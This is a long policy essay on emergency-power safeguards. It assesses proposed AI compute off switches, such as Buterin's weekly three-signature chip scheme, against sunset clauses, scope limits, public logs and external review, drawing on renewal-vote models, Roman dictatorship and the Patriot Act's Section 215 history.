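# Sunset clauses and narrow mandates as safeguards against the expansion of emergency powers

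## The AI off switch and the four safeguards proposed for it

Emergency powers are legal authorities that let a government, or a body acting for several governments, do in a crisis what it may not do in ordinary times. Legislators write some of them, called standby powers, in advance and expect them to go unused until a crisis occurs. A long-standing worry is that emergency powers grow. A measure may outlast the crisis that produced it, or officials may find other uses for it, and over the years it may become part of normal government. Two common remedies are the sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it, and the narrow mandate, which limits the power to named purposes, targets or methods.

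An AI "off switch" is any standby power to halt or sharply cut large-scale AI computing. Some people who work on AI safety want one, but nobody has built it. Supporters fear that an AI system could one day do catastrophic damage before anyone has time to prepare. Critics tend to worry that whoever held the switch could misuse it.

### Buterin's proposal

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) briefly describes one version of the switch. Buterin created the blockchain network Ethereum, and "d/acc" is his name for speeding up technologies that protect people without giving central authorities more power. He is therefore an unlikely and reluctant advocate of a worldwide switch. Critics had told him that if very capable AI is only a few years off, building good defences is not enough and someone must also slow the dangerous work. His first answer is legal liability, above all for the users of AI.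 He would support the switch if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

To create the off switch, manufacturers would put a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. Once a week the chip would check for signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. The hardware would run for another week if all three signatures arrived and would otherwise stop. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the bodies would have no practical way to let one machine run without letting all of them run. The switch is meant to allow more time to prepare at a critical moment by cutting the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99% for one or two years. Buterin argues that until then, the switch's existence alone would do developers little harm.

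A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from a message and a secret key. The signer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the number fits the message. Only a holder of the secret key can feasibly produce the number, and changing a single character of the message breaks the match. In Buterin's scheme the message would amount to "AI hardware may run this week", and the three secret keys would be authorization keys, whose signatures permit AI chips to keep running. The check establishes which key signed, but not who had the key, whether the body followed its own rules, or why a signature failed to arrive. Signature algorithms also do not stay secure for ever, and the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that those built into hardware may be difficult to update during a device's life, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum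 shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

Under the three-signature rule, the chips run only if all three bodies sign, so any one body could halt the world's industrial AI hardware by refusing, and the other two could not restart it. A government with enough influence over one body could also force a halt. The main restraint is that refusing to sign would also shut down the hardware of that body's own allies.

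Buterin has continued to support the general idea. In March 2026, he responded to US Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a halt to AI data centres by saying that the capacity to cut computing by 90 to 99% would be a better policy (Basu, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*). In November, he moved closer to Sanders's position, calling slower growth in computing "quite net good" (quoted in Frances, 2026, *Crypto Bubble Check*).

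### Four safeguards, and how many of them he names

The sunset clause is the best known safeguard. The US Congress, for example, attached expiry dates to some of the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, so that they would end unless Congress voted to keep them. The most important part of such a clause is the expiry default, which is what happens if the term runs out and nobody acts. Buterin gives his switch no end date, though he calls both liability and the switch "temporary stopgaps", arguing that whatever a supercomputer can do today a laptop can probably do five years later. But this forecast doesn't require anyone to end the switch. It may even lead to wider powers, because if dangerous computing moves onto laptops, the bodies in charge will have a serious reason to ask for control of laptops.

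Buterin's proposal is much stronger on scope limits, which confine a power to named purposes, targets or methods, as when a law lets police search only for weapons. His switch applies only to industrial hardware, and he expects the nuisance of a weekly online check to create pressure against extending it to consumers. The all-or-nothing signatures also limit the method, since they rule out selective use. He wants this limit because he expects any ordinary law that orders a shutdown to gradually gain exemptions, starting with one for the military.

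The trigger is a weakness in his scope limit, though. Buterin writes of warning signs that near-superintelligent AI is beginning to risk catastrophic damage, but he doesn't define the signs or say who would judge them. He seems to have addressed this elsewhere. According to *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, a report on the Israeli news site Srugim, he has suggested "slowdown triggers" that governments and companies would agree on beforehand: a global pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment from automation, or signs of losing control of the technology. Agreed triggers would be an improvement, but the list is also a slight cause for concern, because mass unemployment, however serious, is a different problem from the one he designed the switch for.

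A public log is a publicly readable record of each use of a power. In the strict form, called a transparency log, the keepers can add entries but cannot change or remove any without being noticed. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. Buterin offers a similar option, in which chips could require proof that the week's signatures had appeared on a blockchain. This would record every week of permission, but a halt would appear only as a gap, without the reasons that people would most want to see.

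External review means scrutiny by a court, board, inspector or inquiry outside the body that uses the power. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, for example, reports on how the authorities use those laws. Buterin mentions random inspections, but these would check that machine owners' hardware contains the chip, and his scheme has no one to review the signers. The requirement that one signer be a non-military body affects who makes the decisions but gives no outsider a right to question them.

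Of the four safeguards, Buterin works out one, offers a partial form of another as an extra, and leaves out the end date and the review of the signers. It would be unfair to read much into this, because he was writing a short passage in a long essay, not drafting a treaty. He clearly sees the danger of concentrated power over AI, although the switch itself still lacks the institutions to guard against it. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he warned that putting all power over AI into one organisation would create a "Big Brother from which there is no escape". More recently, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he has called for institutional checks on whoever leads in AI and for participation beyond a small group of companies or countries.

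### How a standby power grows

An emergency power can grow without anyone deciding that it should, most simply when a legislature renews it out of habit. If the power has caused no scandal by its expiry date and letting it lapse feels risky, the legislature extends it. An AI off switch would be especially prone to this, because a switch that has never been used leaves almost no record on which to judge it. Its supporters could truthfully say that it had done no harm and might be needed next year.

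Reinterpretation is harder to see, because the text stays the same while officials or judges read more into it. "Industrial-scale", "critical" and "near-superintelligent" can all be read broadly. Numerical limits seem safer, but they have their own problem. In a rival proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would block the training of AI models above a set amount of computation. They point out that better algorithms will make any fixed threshold obsolete, since developers will need less computation for the same result. They therefore want regulators to be able to revise the threshold quickly, and cite the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission can update its own threshold without full parliamentary approval. The argument is sound, but it also means that the power could widen year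 by year without a vote.

The two proposals differ sharply on function creep, the gradual use of a power for purposes other than the one that justified it. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour, among other tools, offline licences, which are signed messages that let a chip do a set amount of work before it needs a new licence. The licensing authority could refuse renewal when a chip is found in a prohibited jurisdiction, has links to a disallowed actor, or falls under new export controls. These grounds for refusal make the pause button a means of imposing sanctions from the start. The bodies Buterin proposes could not punish one country or company without stopping everyone. This seems to be the best feature of his design and the one a government is most likely to want removed.

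Finally, lawmakers can copy a temporary power into permanent law. Suppose a country makes the weekly check a standard condition for selling AI chips, to enforce its trade rules. If the treaty behind the off switch then ends on schedule, the check stays in force even though the sunset clause worked exactly as written. Scholars use the word "ratchet" for the general claim that governments never fully give up the powers they gain in a crisis.

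No single safeguard blocks all of these routes. An end date forces a decision about renewal but does not limit how officials interpret the text between renewals. Scope limits address reinterpretation and new purposes if someone enforces them, and logs and reviewers can supply the facts for that enforcement. All four safeguards are weak against copying, because passing permanent laws is part of a legislature's ordinary job.

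### Two things that can expire

People who ask for an off switch with an expiry date may mean either of two things, which have opposite effects.

One is a permission to run, such as Buterin's weekly signatures or the licences of Al Ramiah and colleagues, which lets the hardware work for a limited time or a certain amount of computation. The chips stop when the permission expires unless someone renews it.

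The other is a mandate to control, which is a body's legal authority to grant or withhold those permissions. Freese (2026) argues in *The Pause Button Nobody Owns* that a real pause button depends mainly on who has the political authority to press it. This authority can also have an end date. If the mandate expires without renewal, the body loses its authority and the chips should be free of its control.

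A sunset clause usually applies to the mandate. If one were added to Buterin's current design, the three bodies would lose their authority to sign on the day the mandate ended. Without their signatures, the industrial hardware would shut down within a week, as it would in an emergency, even though the controls had legally ended. Legislators would foresee this and renew the mandate every time to avoid a worldwide shutdown, so the clause would guarantee the habitual renewal it was meant to prevent. The hardware would need some way to distinguish a body that refuses permission from one that no longer exists.

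If the mandate expired in the middle of a justified halt, all the idle hardware would become available at once, perhaps when using it was most dangerous. Much of the disagreement over expiry dates for an off switch is about whether to risk ending a justified halt too early or letting control become permanent. People who think runaway AI is the main danger will want the hardware to stay off by default, while those who think it is permanent control will want the hardware to be free to run.

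### Evidence about a switch that nobody has built

Because no AI off switch exists, evidence about its safeguards has to come from other powers and other machines. Formal theory can show what follows when a power lapses unless renewed, including who gains bargaining strength as the expiry date approaches. But its assumptions usually concern a legislature and an executive, and theory alone cannot establish that they fit three international bodies with no common electorate.

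The history of a single statute provides detail that models lack, and it is the best source for spotting reinterpretation, which vote counts don't record. But writers choose famous cases, and few historians study a power that expired quietly. Counting renewals across many emergencies corrects for this, but it treats renewals that the facts justified the same as those that came from inertia. Comparisons between countries can test whether emergencies and democratic decline occur together. It is much harder to show that one causes the other, since governments that already lean towards authoritarian rule may also be quicker to declare an emergency.

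Sanctions, financial controls and internet blocking are the closest structural parallels to an off switch, because they also work through a few chokepoints, such as banks and network operators. Their history can show how chokepoints come to be used for new purposes. But most of these controls target a particular person, firm or website, and they may have spread in large part because adding one more name is easy. Their history is therefore a better guide to selective licences than to Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures, for which it probably overstates the risk of expansion.

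Reviewers with access to secret files can find misuse that outsiders would miss. However, they see only what the law lets them demand, and they cannot tell how an agency would have behaved without review. The cryptographic logs now in use show that outsiders can detect tampering with a very large public record, but not that anyone with power will act on what they detect. Chip designs are even weaker evidence. They can show that a mechanism is coherent, but no one can know how well it would resist a determined state until someone builds the hardware and attacks it.

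Most of this material also concerns powers that were used repeatedly. An off switch that worked as intended would go unused for years and then be used once, affecting everyone. The past is a fair guide to the years of disuse, when mandates come up for renewal and definitions gradually change, but it is much less useful for predicting what happens when a two-year halt is due to end and one of the three bodies does not want to sign.

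## What theory predicts when a power must be renewed

A permanent law stays in force until a legislature repeals it, while a law with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that this default is the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws, but that it matters a great deal because passing any law is slow and difficult. With a sunset clause, supporters of a power must pass a law to keep it, rather than opponents having to pass one to end it.

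The First Congress debated this when James Madison proposed an expiry date for a law taxing imports. Some members thought the date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry answered that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block the repeal. Madison's proposal won, and Gerry's answer is still the main argument for sunset clauses.

### Counting the votes

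Suppose a legislature has a single chamber of 100 members, all of them vote, and the president wants to keep an emergency power. If the power has no expiry date, its opponents must pass a repeal. The president will veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the chamber, or 67 votes. If the power has an expiry date, its supporters must pass a renewal, which takes 51 votes, so 50 opponents can end the power.

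The sunset therefore changes the outcome only when 50 to 66 members oppose the power. If fewer oppose it, the power survives even with a sunset, and if more do, it ends even without one. Opposition in the US Congress fell in this range in 2019, when Congress voted to end the border emergency but could not override the veto.

The range shifts with the rules of the chamber and the views of the president:

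| Situation | Opponents needed to end a permanent power | Opponents needed to end an expiring power | Sunset changes the outcome with |
|---|---|---|---|
| President wants to keep the power | 67 | 50 | 50 to 66 opponents |
| The same, but a bill needs 60 votes to reach a final vote | 67 | 41 | 41 to 66 opponents |
| President wants to end the power | 51 | 34 | 34 to 50 opponents |

The last row matters after an election, because a new president who dislikes an inherited power can veto its renewal and then needs only 34 senators to sustain the veto.

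The effect could be even larger for an AI off switch under three international bodies. If the mandate had no end date and all three had to agree to end it, any one of them could keep it in force indefinitely (diplomats call a similar problem in the UN Security Council the reverse veto). If the mandate expired unless all three agreed to renew it, any one of them could end it. Whenever the bodies disagreed, the presence or absence of an end date would determine whether the mandate continued.

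Sunsets also affect whether a vote takes place. An unpopular power can survive for years because no committee chair wants to spend time on it. An expiry date puts it on the agenda. Gersen reports that expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of congressional committee chairs in 1992.

On renewal day, members compare the power with the law that will apply if it lapses, whereas the example assumes they only like or dislike the power itself. According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the underlying permanent policy, not on the temporary policy. A member who dislikes a power may still vote for it because the alternative is worse. Members would make the same comparison if an off switch stopped the hardware when the mandate ended, so the 51-vote hurdle is a weak safeguard unless the drafters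 also choose a fallback that legislators could accept.

### Choosing the interval

A simple model shows why more frequent votes may not give better protection. Suppose the legislature refuses each renewal with the same probability *q*. The power then lasts exactly *n* terms with probability (1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1) × *q*, because the legislature must approve *n* − 1 renewals and refuse the next. On average it lasts 1/*q* terms, counting the original one.

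With monthly renewals and a 1% chance of refusal each time, the power lasts 100 months on average, or a little over eight years. With yearly renewals and a 20% chance of refusal, it lasts five years on average. The power therefore lasts longer under the monthly system, despite twelve times as many votes a year. Monthly votes would have to fail about one time in 60 to bring the average down to five years. The chance that the power lasts more than ten years is about 30% under the monthly system and 11% under the yearly one.

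Shortening the term therefore helps only if legislators do not become proportionately less likely to refuse renewal. They may well become so, since little happens in a month that could change anyone's mind. At the other extreme, Gersen expects interest groups to treat a ten-year law as permanent until its expiry approaches. Even with a three-year term, opponents have little reason to fight for early repeal of a law that will soon expire by itself, a drawback that advocates of sunsets seldom mention.

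The model's weakest assumption is that *q* stays constant. In practice it depends on information, on crises and on habit.

What legislators learn while a law is in force can make renewal more or less likely. Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that legislators know more at renewal than they did at the start, which matters most when the first decision was a guess. But the trial period can also mislead them. If compliance is expensive and firms expect the law to lapse, they may put off complying, which makes the law look less effective than it would have been had they complied. A chipmaker, for example, might delay an expensive redesign.

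A crisis can push *q* close to zero, because a legislature that votes a month after an attack will hardly ever refuse, whatever the power's record. Gersen notes that people often overestimate new and vivid dangers, and he favours temporary laws partly because they let fear subside before anyone makes a long commitment. This works only if the renewal date falls in a quiet period, which nobody can ensure in advance.

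Habit may undermine the model most. Suppose the chance of refusal starts at 20% but halves with each renewal, as members get used to voting yes. The power then has about a 65% chance of never ending, so its average life is infinite. Israel somewhat resembles this case. Ackerman (2004) noted in *The Emergency Constitution* that the country had been under an official state of emergency since its creation, although each declaration expired within a year unless a simple majority renewed it.

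Renewal is not always a formality. Gersen finds examples of almost every outcome in the US Congress, which let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992 but made a job tax credit permanent despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. These examples are anecdotes, as he acknowledges, and most of them concern taxes and spending. They show that *q* is neither zero nor one, but we can't use them to estimate it for emergency powers.

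### Rome and a term that nobody could renew

The surest way to stop habitual renewal is to forbid it. The Roman Republic did this with the dictatorship, an office it used in crises for about three hundred years. Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, describes the procedure. The Senate proposed a dictatorship to the two consuls, the ordinary heads of government. One or both of them chose the dictator. Because a consul could not choose himself, neither had much reason to give up his authority without a real need. The dictator served for at most six months, and nobody could extend the term. He depended on the Senate for money and had no authority to start an offensive war.

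Within those limits, a Roman dictator faced almost no control. Citizens could not appeal against his measures, according to the ancient history site Livius. Even so, Ackerman writes that none of the roughly ninety dictators stayed past the six-month limit or used his powers to name another dictator when his term ended.

Roman politics probably explains part of that impressive record. Consuls served for only a year, and the men who held these offices came from a small aristocracy that was used to taking turns. The limits on a dictator's task also held less well than the limit on his term. Livius reports that Romans appointed dictators to run difficult elections and settle constitutional disputes, which are very different tasks from repelling an invasion.

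Julius Caesar made himself dictator for life long after the old form of the office had fallen out of use in 202 BC. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a series of essays on a history blog, argues that the Republic had already been essentially dead for several years by then. If so, Caesar is poor evidence that temporary dictatorships destroy republics. His case does show that a term limit depends on other institutions strong enough to enforce it.

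The political scientist Clinton Rossiter took Rome as his model in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), which Rudenstine revisited in *Roman Roots for an Imperial Presidency* (2013). Rossiter thought that democracies could not survive great crises without concentrating power, and he set eleven conditions for doing so safely. The crisis must threaten the state and its constitutional order. Those who will hold the power must not decide when it begins or ends, and the government must arrange at the outset for it to end. While the power lasts, its holders must obey the law, go no further than the crisis requires and remain answerable for what they do. Their measures must not be permanent, and afterwards the country must return as fully as possible to its earlier condition.

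Only some of Rossiter's conditions concern time. Buterin's off switch would fail the condition about who decides, because the bodies that withhold the signatures would also choose when to start and end the halt. A Roman solution would give those choices to someone who does not hold a key. A weakness of Rossiter's conditions is that most of them require someone to judge whether they have been met. It is easy to check whether six months have passed, but people can disagree indefinitely about whether a measure went further than the crisis required.

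### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman admires the Roman model but thinks it impractical today, because a modern democracy would not replace an experienced prime minister with a temporary dictator in the middle of a crisis. He proposes requiring larger majorities as an emergency continues. The executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature were not in session. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

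In a chamber of 100, blocking the first approval would take 50 members, the second 41, the third 31 and the fourth 21. A power with 70 supporters would pass three votes and end at the fourth, after six or seven months, even if nobody changed sides. In the renewal model, the scheme raises *q* as the emergency ages, whereas habit lowers it.

Ackerman expects the rule to influence people well before the 80% vote. He expects an executive that knows it will soon need the opposition's votes to use its powers more carefully. Legislators with doubts could support the emergency at first, when opposing it would be politically dangerous and change nothing, and later defend a vote against it by saying they had already voted for it twice. He also argues that the harm grows with time, since six months in detention without the usual evidence damages a life far more than a week does. In The American Prospect,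 he says he is not attached to the exact numbers.

He concedes that his scheme gives the executive another motive for secrecy, because it could lose the next vote if news of innocent detainees got out. He therefore wants minority parties to control some of the information. In his reply, *The Priority of Morality*, the law professor David Cole accepts that the rising majorities might end emergencies on time, but objects that they leave open the harder question of which powers a government should have in the meantime.

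Ackerman designed the scheme for occasional terrorist attacks, which he believes cause panic but do not threaten the existence of the state, so ending the emergency a little early is a tolerable mistake. Supporters of an AI off switch fear a catastrophe that might be irreversible, and they would not want 21 members out of 100 to be able to restart the hardware. Requiring rising majorities would work better for renewing the mandate while the switch is unused than for extending a halt already under way, although a small minority could still remove the switch before anyone needed it.

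### Whether there is a ratchet to stop

All of these limits are based on the assumption that emergency powers tend to persist. The economic historian Robert Higgs gave this idea its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which argues that American government expanded in the world wars and the Depression and then shrank, but never returned to its earlier path. His explanation is partly ideological, in that people who have lived under a larger government come to accept it as normal. Bradley (2013) describes a legal version of the worry, in which a government exploits an emergency to gain power and the resulting precedents distort the law in calmer times.

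In *Accommodating emergencies*, the legal scholars Posner and Vermeule reject the ratchet theory. They argue that its proponents have not identified a mechanism that lets powers rise and then prevents them from falling. They also find it implausible that people would accept constitutional changes in a crisis without anticipating the consequences, as the theory requires. They think technology and demographic change better explain the long growth of executive power, and they point out that individual rights have grown too.

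In the 100-member chamber, a frightened majority of 51 can create a permanent power with the president's support, but removing it over a later veto takes 67 votes. The same thresholds protect farm subsidies, so they explain why laws last rather than why emergencies in particular enlarge government. They explain the effect of emergencies only if crises also produce majorities that would not otherwise exist. That seems likely enough for some statutes, but it is a much weaker claim than Higgs's, which is about government as a whole.

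How much a sunset helps depends on why emergency powers persist. It removes the obstacle if they persist because repeal is hard, but it will do much less if people have come to see the powers as normal, since the legislators who vote on renewal will share that view. Persistence is also not always bad. In *Emergencies and political change*, a reply to the law professor Mark Tushnet, Posner and Vermeule argue that emergencies can also free a government from a stagnant status quo. A renewal vote at least gives legislators a chance to keep the good changes and drop the rest.

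Oren Gross, another legal scholar, would rather keep emergency powers out of the law altogether. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003) he argues that officials facing a catastrophe may sometimes have to break the law, provided that they do so openly and then answer for it. The public can ratify their conduct or leave them to face the legal consequences. The official bears the whole burden, starting with no authority and possibly never receiving any. Ackerman fears that officials who have treated lawlessness as a virtue during a panic will stir up more panic and make arbitrary rule permanent.

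Gross's approach has a practical limit for AI. A president can send soldiers somewhere illegally because the soldiers already exist, but nobody can switch off chips remotely unless someone has already built the mechanism. Building it requires years of public preparation and almost certainly a law. The second half of his idea would be easier to apply, because a treaty could make the officials who ordered a halt personally liable unless member states approved it afterwards.

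### Whether a sunset helps harsh laws to pass

Sunset clauses may make bad laws more likely to pass. A legislator who would never accept a power permanently may accept it for three years, and a government that knows this can offer an expiry date to win the last few votes. Gersen agrees that temporary laws are almost certainly easier to enact, and he cites anecdotal evidence that a permanent law is easier to block than an otherwise identical temporary one.

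In the chamber of 100, suppose 45 members would support a harsh power as a permanent law, and another ten would support it only with a sunset. The bill fails without the clause but passes 55 to 45 with it. The sunset then leaves the country worse off even if all ten vote against renewal, because the law will have been in force for three years. If six of them vote to renew, the power survives with 51 votes and may be renewed repeatedly.

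Now suppose that 80 members would have supported the power as a permanent law. It would have passed without the sunset, so the clause gives opponents an extra chance to end it later. Laws passed immediately after an attack often have such broad support. The USA PATRIOT Act, for example, passed by overwhelming margins after September 11. The objection is therefore weakest for laws made in a panic and strongest for controversial powers created in calm times, when a few votes decide whether they pass. A standby power over AI could easily be one of these controversial powers.

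The usual reply is that a sunset also forces disclosure. Alexander Hamilton made a version of this argument in *Federalist* 26, where he defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund an army for only two years at a time. He argued that each vote would give the opposition a chance to alert the public. Gersen adds that when lobbyists must return to the same legislators for a renewal, the legislators can punish them for having concealed something the last time. The same should apply to an agency that wants its powers renewed, perhaps more strongly, because the agency has no other legislature to ask.

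Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, denies that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Ackerman's point about secrecy supports her, since an approaching vote gives officials a reason to hide their mistakes as well as to explain themselves. Gersen concedes that legislators may examine a law less carefully because it is temporary, and with the job tax credit, they had good evidence and did not act on it. The reply that renewal votes prompt disclosure is persuasive only where legislators can demand the records and could realistically let the power lapse if officials refused. For an unused off switch, those records would have to cover the three bodies' tests, their false alarms and every request to use the keys for another purpose.

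## The Patriot Act's expiry dates, 2001 to 2020

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and gave a small part of it an expiry date. *PATRIOT Act Sunsets* (2004), a briefing by the Center for Democracy and Technology, counts 16 provisions out of more than 150 that were due to end on 31 December 2005. Some of the most disputed powers in the Act had no end date, although some uncontroversial ones did.

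In 2006 Congress made 14 of the Patriot Act's 16 expiring provisions permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two, along with a third power it had added in 2004, until all three expired in March 2020. By then one of them, Section 215, had served for years as the legal basis for collecting the telephone records of most Americans.

### The three powers that kept an end date

All three changed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), under which a special court hears the government's requests to spy on foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) explains each change for members of Congress.

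Section 206 created the "roving" wiretap. Earlier orders had to name the phone or place under surveillance and the company whose help the government needed, so a suspect could escape an order by changing phones. Section 206 let the court order help from companies it could not yet name if the suspect's actions might otherwise defeat the surveillance.

The "lone wolf" provision of 2004 was a response to the case of Zacarias Moussaoui. FBI agents detained him in August 2001 and suspected he was planning an attack with airliners, but the bureau concluded it could not link him to a foreign power and never asked the court for permission to search his laptop. The new provision removed the need for such a link when the target was a foreigner engaged in international terrorism.

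Before 2001 the FBI could use FISA to get business records from only four kinds of business (transport carriers, hotels, storage facilities and car rental firms), and it needed specific facts suggesting that the records concerned a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 extended the power to "any tangible things" held by anyone, and the FBI only had to state that it wanted them for an authorised investigation.

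### Ten deadlines

The first deadline led to a dispute in Congress over renewal. Before the vote, Senator Jon Kyl released a file recording that the Justice Department had not supplied a full report on the expiring provisions, according to FindLaw's *The Important but Flawed USA Patriot Act*. JURIST's *PATRIOT Games* (2006) reports that the House rejected, by 218 votes to 209, a motion to send the renewal bill back to committee and reconsider some of the sunsets. The motion would have passed if five members had switched sides. The Senate unanimously adopted a more restrained bill, and the two chambers did not agree on a single text until March 2006.

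After that, most of the extensions altered nothing except the date:

| New expiry date | Time added | Change to the powers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2006 | About a month | None |
| 31 December 2009 | Nearly four years | Records must be "relevant" to an investigation, and recipients may challenge orders |
| 28 February 2010 | Two months | None |
| 28 February 2011 | One year | None |
| 27 May 2011 | Three months | None |
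| 1 June 2015 | Four years | None |
| 15 December 2019 | Four and a half years | Ban on bulk collection |
| 15 March 2020 | Three months | None |

Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* counts seven renewals before June 2015. The table shows six because it leaves out a second short-term extension, which lasted a few weeks in early 2006. Including that one, Congress passed extensions for nine deadlines, one of them a day late, and none for the tenth.

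The short extensions mostly put off a decision. A legislature that extends a power for two months has not reviewed it, and Congress postponed the decision three times in about eighteen months before passing the four-year extension of 2011. The number of votes on a sunset is therefore a poor measure of how much scrutiny it produced.

### How "relevant" came to mean every call

The government began collecting telephone records without relying on the Patriot Act. The fullest account is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent executive-branch agency whose members had access to classified documents.

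In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect call records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Each authorisation was temporary, and the president renewed it roughly every thirty to sixty days, each time finding that an extraordinary emergency still existed. Several agencies' inspectors general later wrote that the wider surveillance programme had become less a temporary response than "a permanent surveillance tool". Frequent renewal gave little protection because the president both used the power and decided whether to renew it, which Rossiter's conditions for emergency government were meant to prevent.

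The move into FISA started with Internet metadata, such as the "to" and "from" lines of emails. In March 2004, the president stopped the bulk collection of this data after Justice Department lawyers questioned the legal basis of parts of the programme. The government then asked the FISA court to approve the same kind of collection under a section on devices that record dialled numbers. Judge Kollar-Kotelly agreed in July 2004. She accepted that only a very small percentage of the data would bear directly on terrorism, but reasoned that all of it was "relevant" because investigators needed the whole mass to find that small part.

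In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was intercepting international calls and emails without warrants, and *USA Today* reporters were looking into the collection of phone records. The phone companies worried about handing over those records on the president's authority alone, so the government sought a court order compelling them to do so.

Meanwhile, Congress renewed Section 215 in March 2006 and made its test stricter, requiring reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an authorised investigation. In May the government's lawyers argued that every American call record met the new test, because the NSA's method of analysis worked only with bulk data. They relied heavily on the 2004 ruling but did not discuss its limitation to channels relatively likely to carry terrorist messages, or why the records should go to the NSA when the statute mentions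 only the FBI.

Judge Malcolm Howard approved the request on 24 May 2006 in a ten-page order, with no opinion explaining his reasons. The order lasted about ninety days, and the court kept renewing it. The NSA went on receiving the same records without a break.

Congress had added the word "relevant" in 2006 as a restriction, but the board thought this reading of it was circular and had no limit. A record counted as relevant because it belonged to a collection that might contain something useful, as almost any collection might.

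The court did restrict how the NSA could use the records. Analysts could search only for a number they had reasonable grounds to link with terrorism. They could then look at that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If every phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would reach just over a million numbers.

Even this restriction failed for more than two years. An automated "alert list" compared incoming records with nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had passed the required test when the government reported the problem in January 2009. The NSA said it had thought the court's rules covered only "archived" data, not records on their way into the database. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity". The board found no bad faith in any of the violations and attributed them to the programme's complexity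 and size.

### What legislators could have known

In March 2006 most members of Congress had no way of knowing that they were about to make it possible for the government to move the telephone part of the president's programme under Section 215. The president had told a few senior members about the programme, but the telephone part and the plan to move it were classified. While members debated how tightly to draft the section, government lawyers were preparing to use it this way, and nobody mentioned the plan in the public debate.

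Members of Congress had a better chance to learn how the law was being used before the 2010 and 2011 extensions. Each time, the intelligence and judiciary committees received the court's first order and the government's application. Committee rules kept other members from reading these documents, so the executive branch gave them a five-page briefing paper instead. They could read it in a secure room for a limited time, but could not copy it or take their notes away, and most could not ask their own staff for help.

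The paper disclosed the main fact, which was that court orders covered records of "substantially all" the calls the companies handled, including calls made entirely within the United States. A member who read it carefully would have understood that the programme was enormous. However, the paper contained no legal analysis, and it mentioned compliance problems without indicating how serious they had been.

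Access also got worse in 2011. The Senate committee again made the paper available to all senators, but the House intelligence committee did not offer it to all representatives. Those first elected in November 2010 had also missed the earlier version. Unless they sat on the right committee or attended a briefing by officials, they had probably never heard of the programme when they voted on extending it for four years.

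The government and some judges then used the extensions to argue that the programme was legal. American courts sometimes presume that a legislature that re-enacts a law accepts how courts and officials have interpreted it, so they reasoned that Congress had accepted bulk collection by twice extending Section 215 while it was going on. The board rightly rejected this argument. Congress had only moved a date, and no court had yet written an opinion for members to accept. The FISA court first explained its reasoning on the telephone programme in August 2013. But the argument had persuaded judges, which shows a risk of sunset clauses that their supporters rarely discuss: an uninformed renewal can leave a power on firmer legal ground than if there had been no vote.

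### What the programme had achieved

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents on the programme to the *Guardian*, which published the first story on 5 June 2013. The intelligence agencies responded with a list of 54 counterterrorism successes, 12 of which involved Section 215 records. The board examined those 12 and sorted them by what the records contributed, placing some cases in more than one category.

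In five cases the records helped to show that a foreign suspect or plot had no contacts in the United States. In seven they added or confirmed details about people the government already knew of, nearly always by repeating what the FBI had found by other means. In four they reached investigators quickly in a fast-moving case, though this didn't disrupt an attack in any of them. In one case they arguably led to a previously unknown suspect, who had sent money to a foreign terrorist organisation and was not planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. It knew of no case in which the records directly helped to discover or stop a plot.

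The agencies chose the 12 cases themselves, presumably as their best, so the sample should have favoured the programme. The board also accepted that intelligence is cumulative and that a tool can be useful without stopping an attack on its own. But its members split three to two on the key findings about the programme's value, according to the later *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze*. Any such disagreement is partly about how much a marginal benefit is worth, which counting cases cannot settle.

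The majority also concluded that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. In May 2015 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the same conclusion, according to a later report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The three powers were due to expire less than a month after the ruling.

### The deadline of 2015

The Senate blocked a reform bill in November 2014, more than six months before the deadline. It had still not agreed on a replacement by 1 June 2015, and all three powers lapsed. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act a day later. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that the intelligence agencies reported no disruption from the gap. One day was too short to determine whether the powers were needed, but it showed that Congress could miss the deadline without an immediate disaster.

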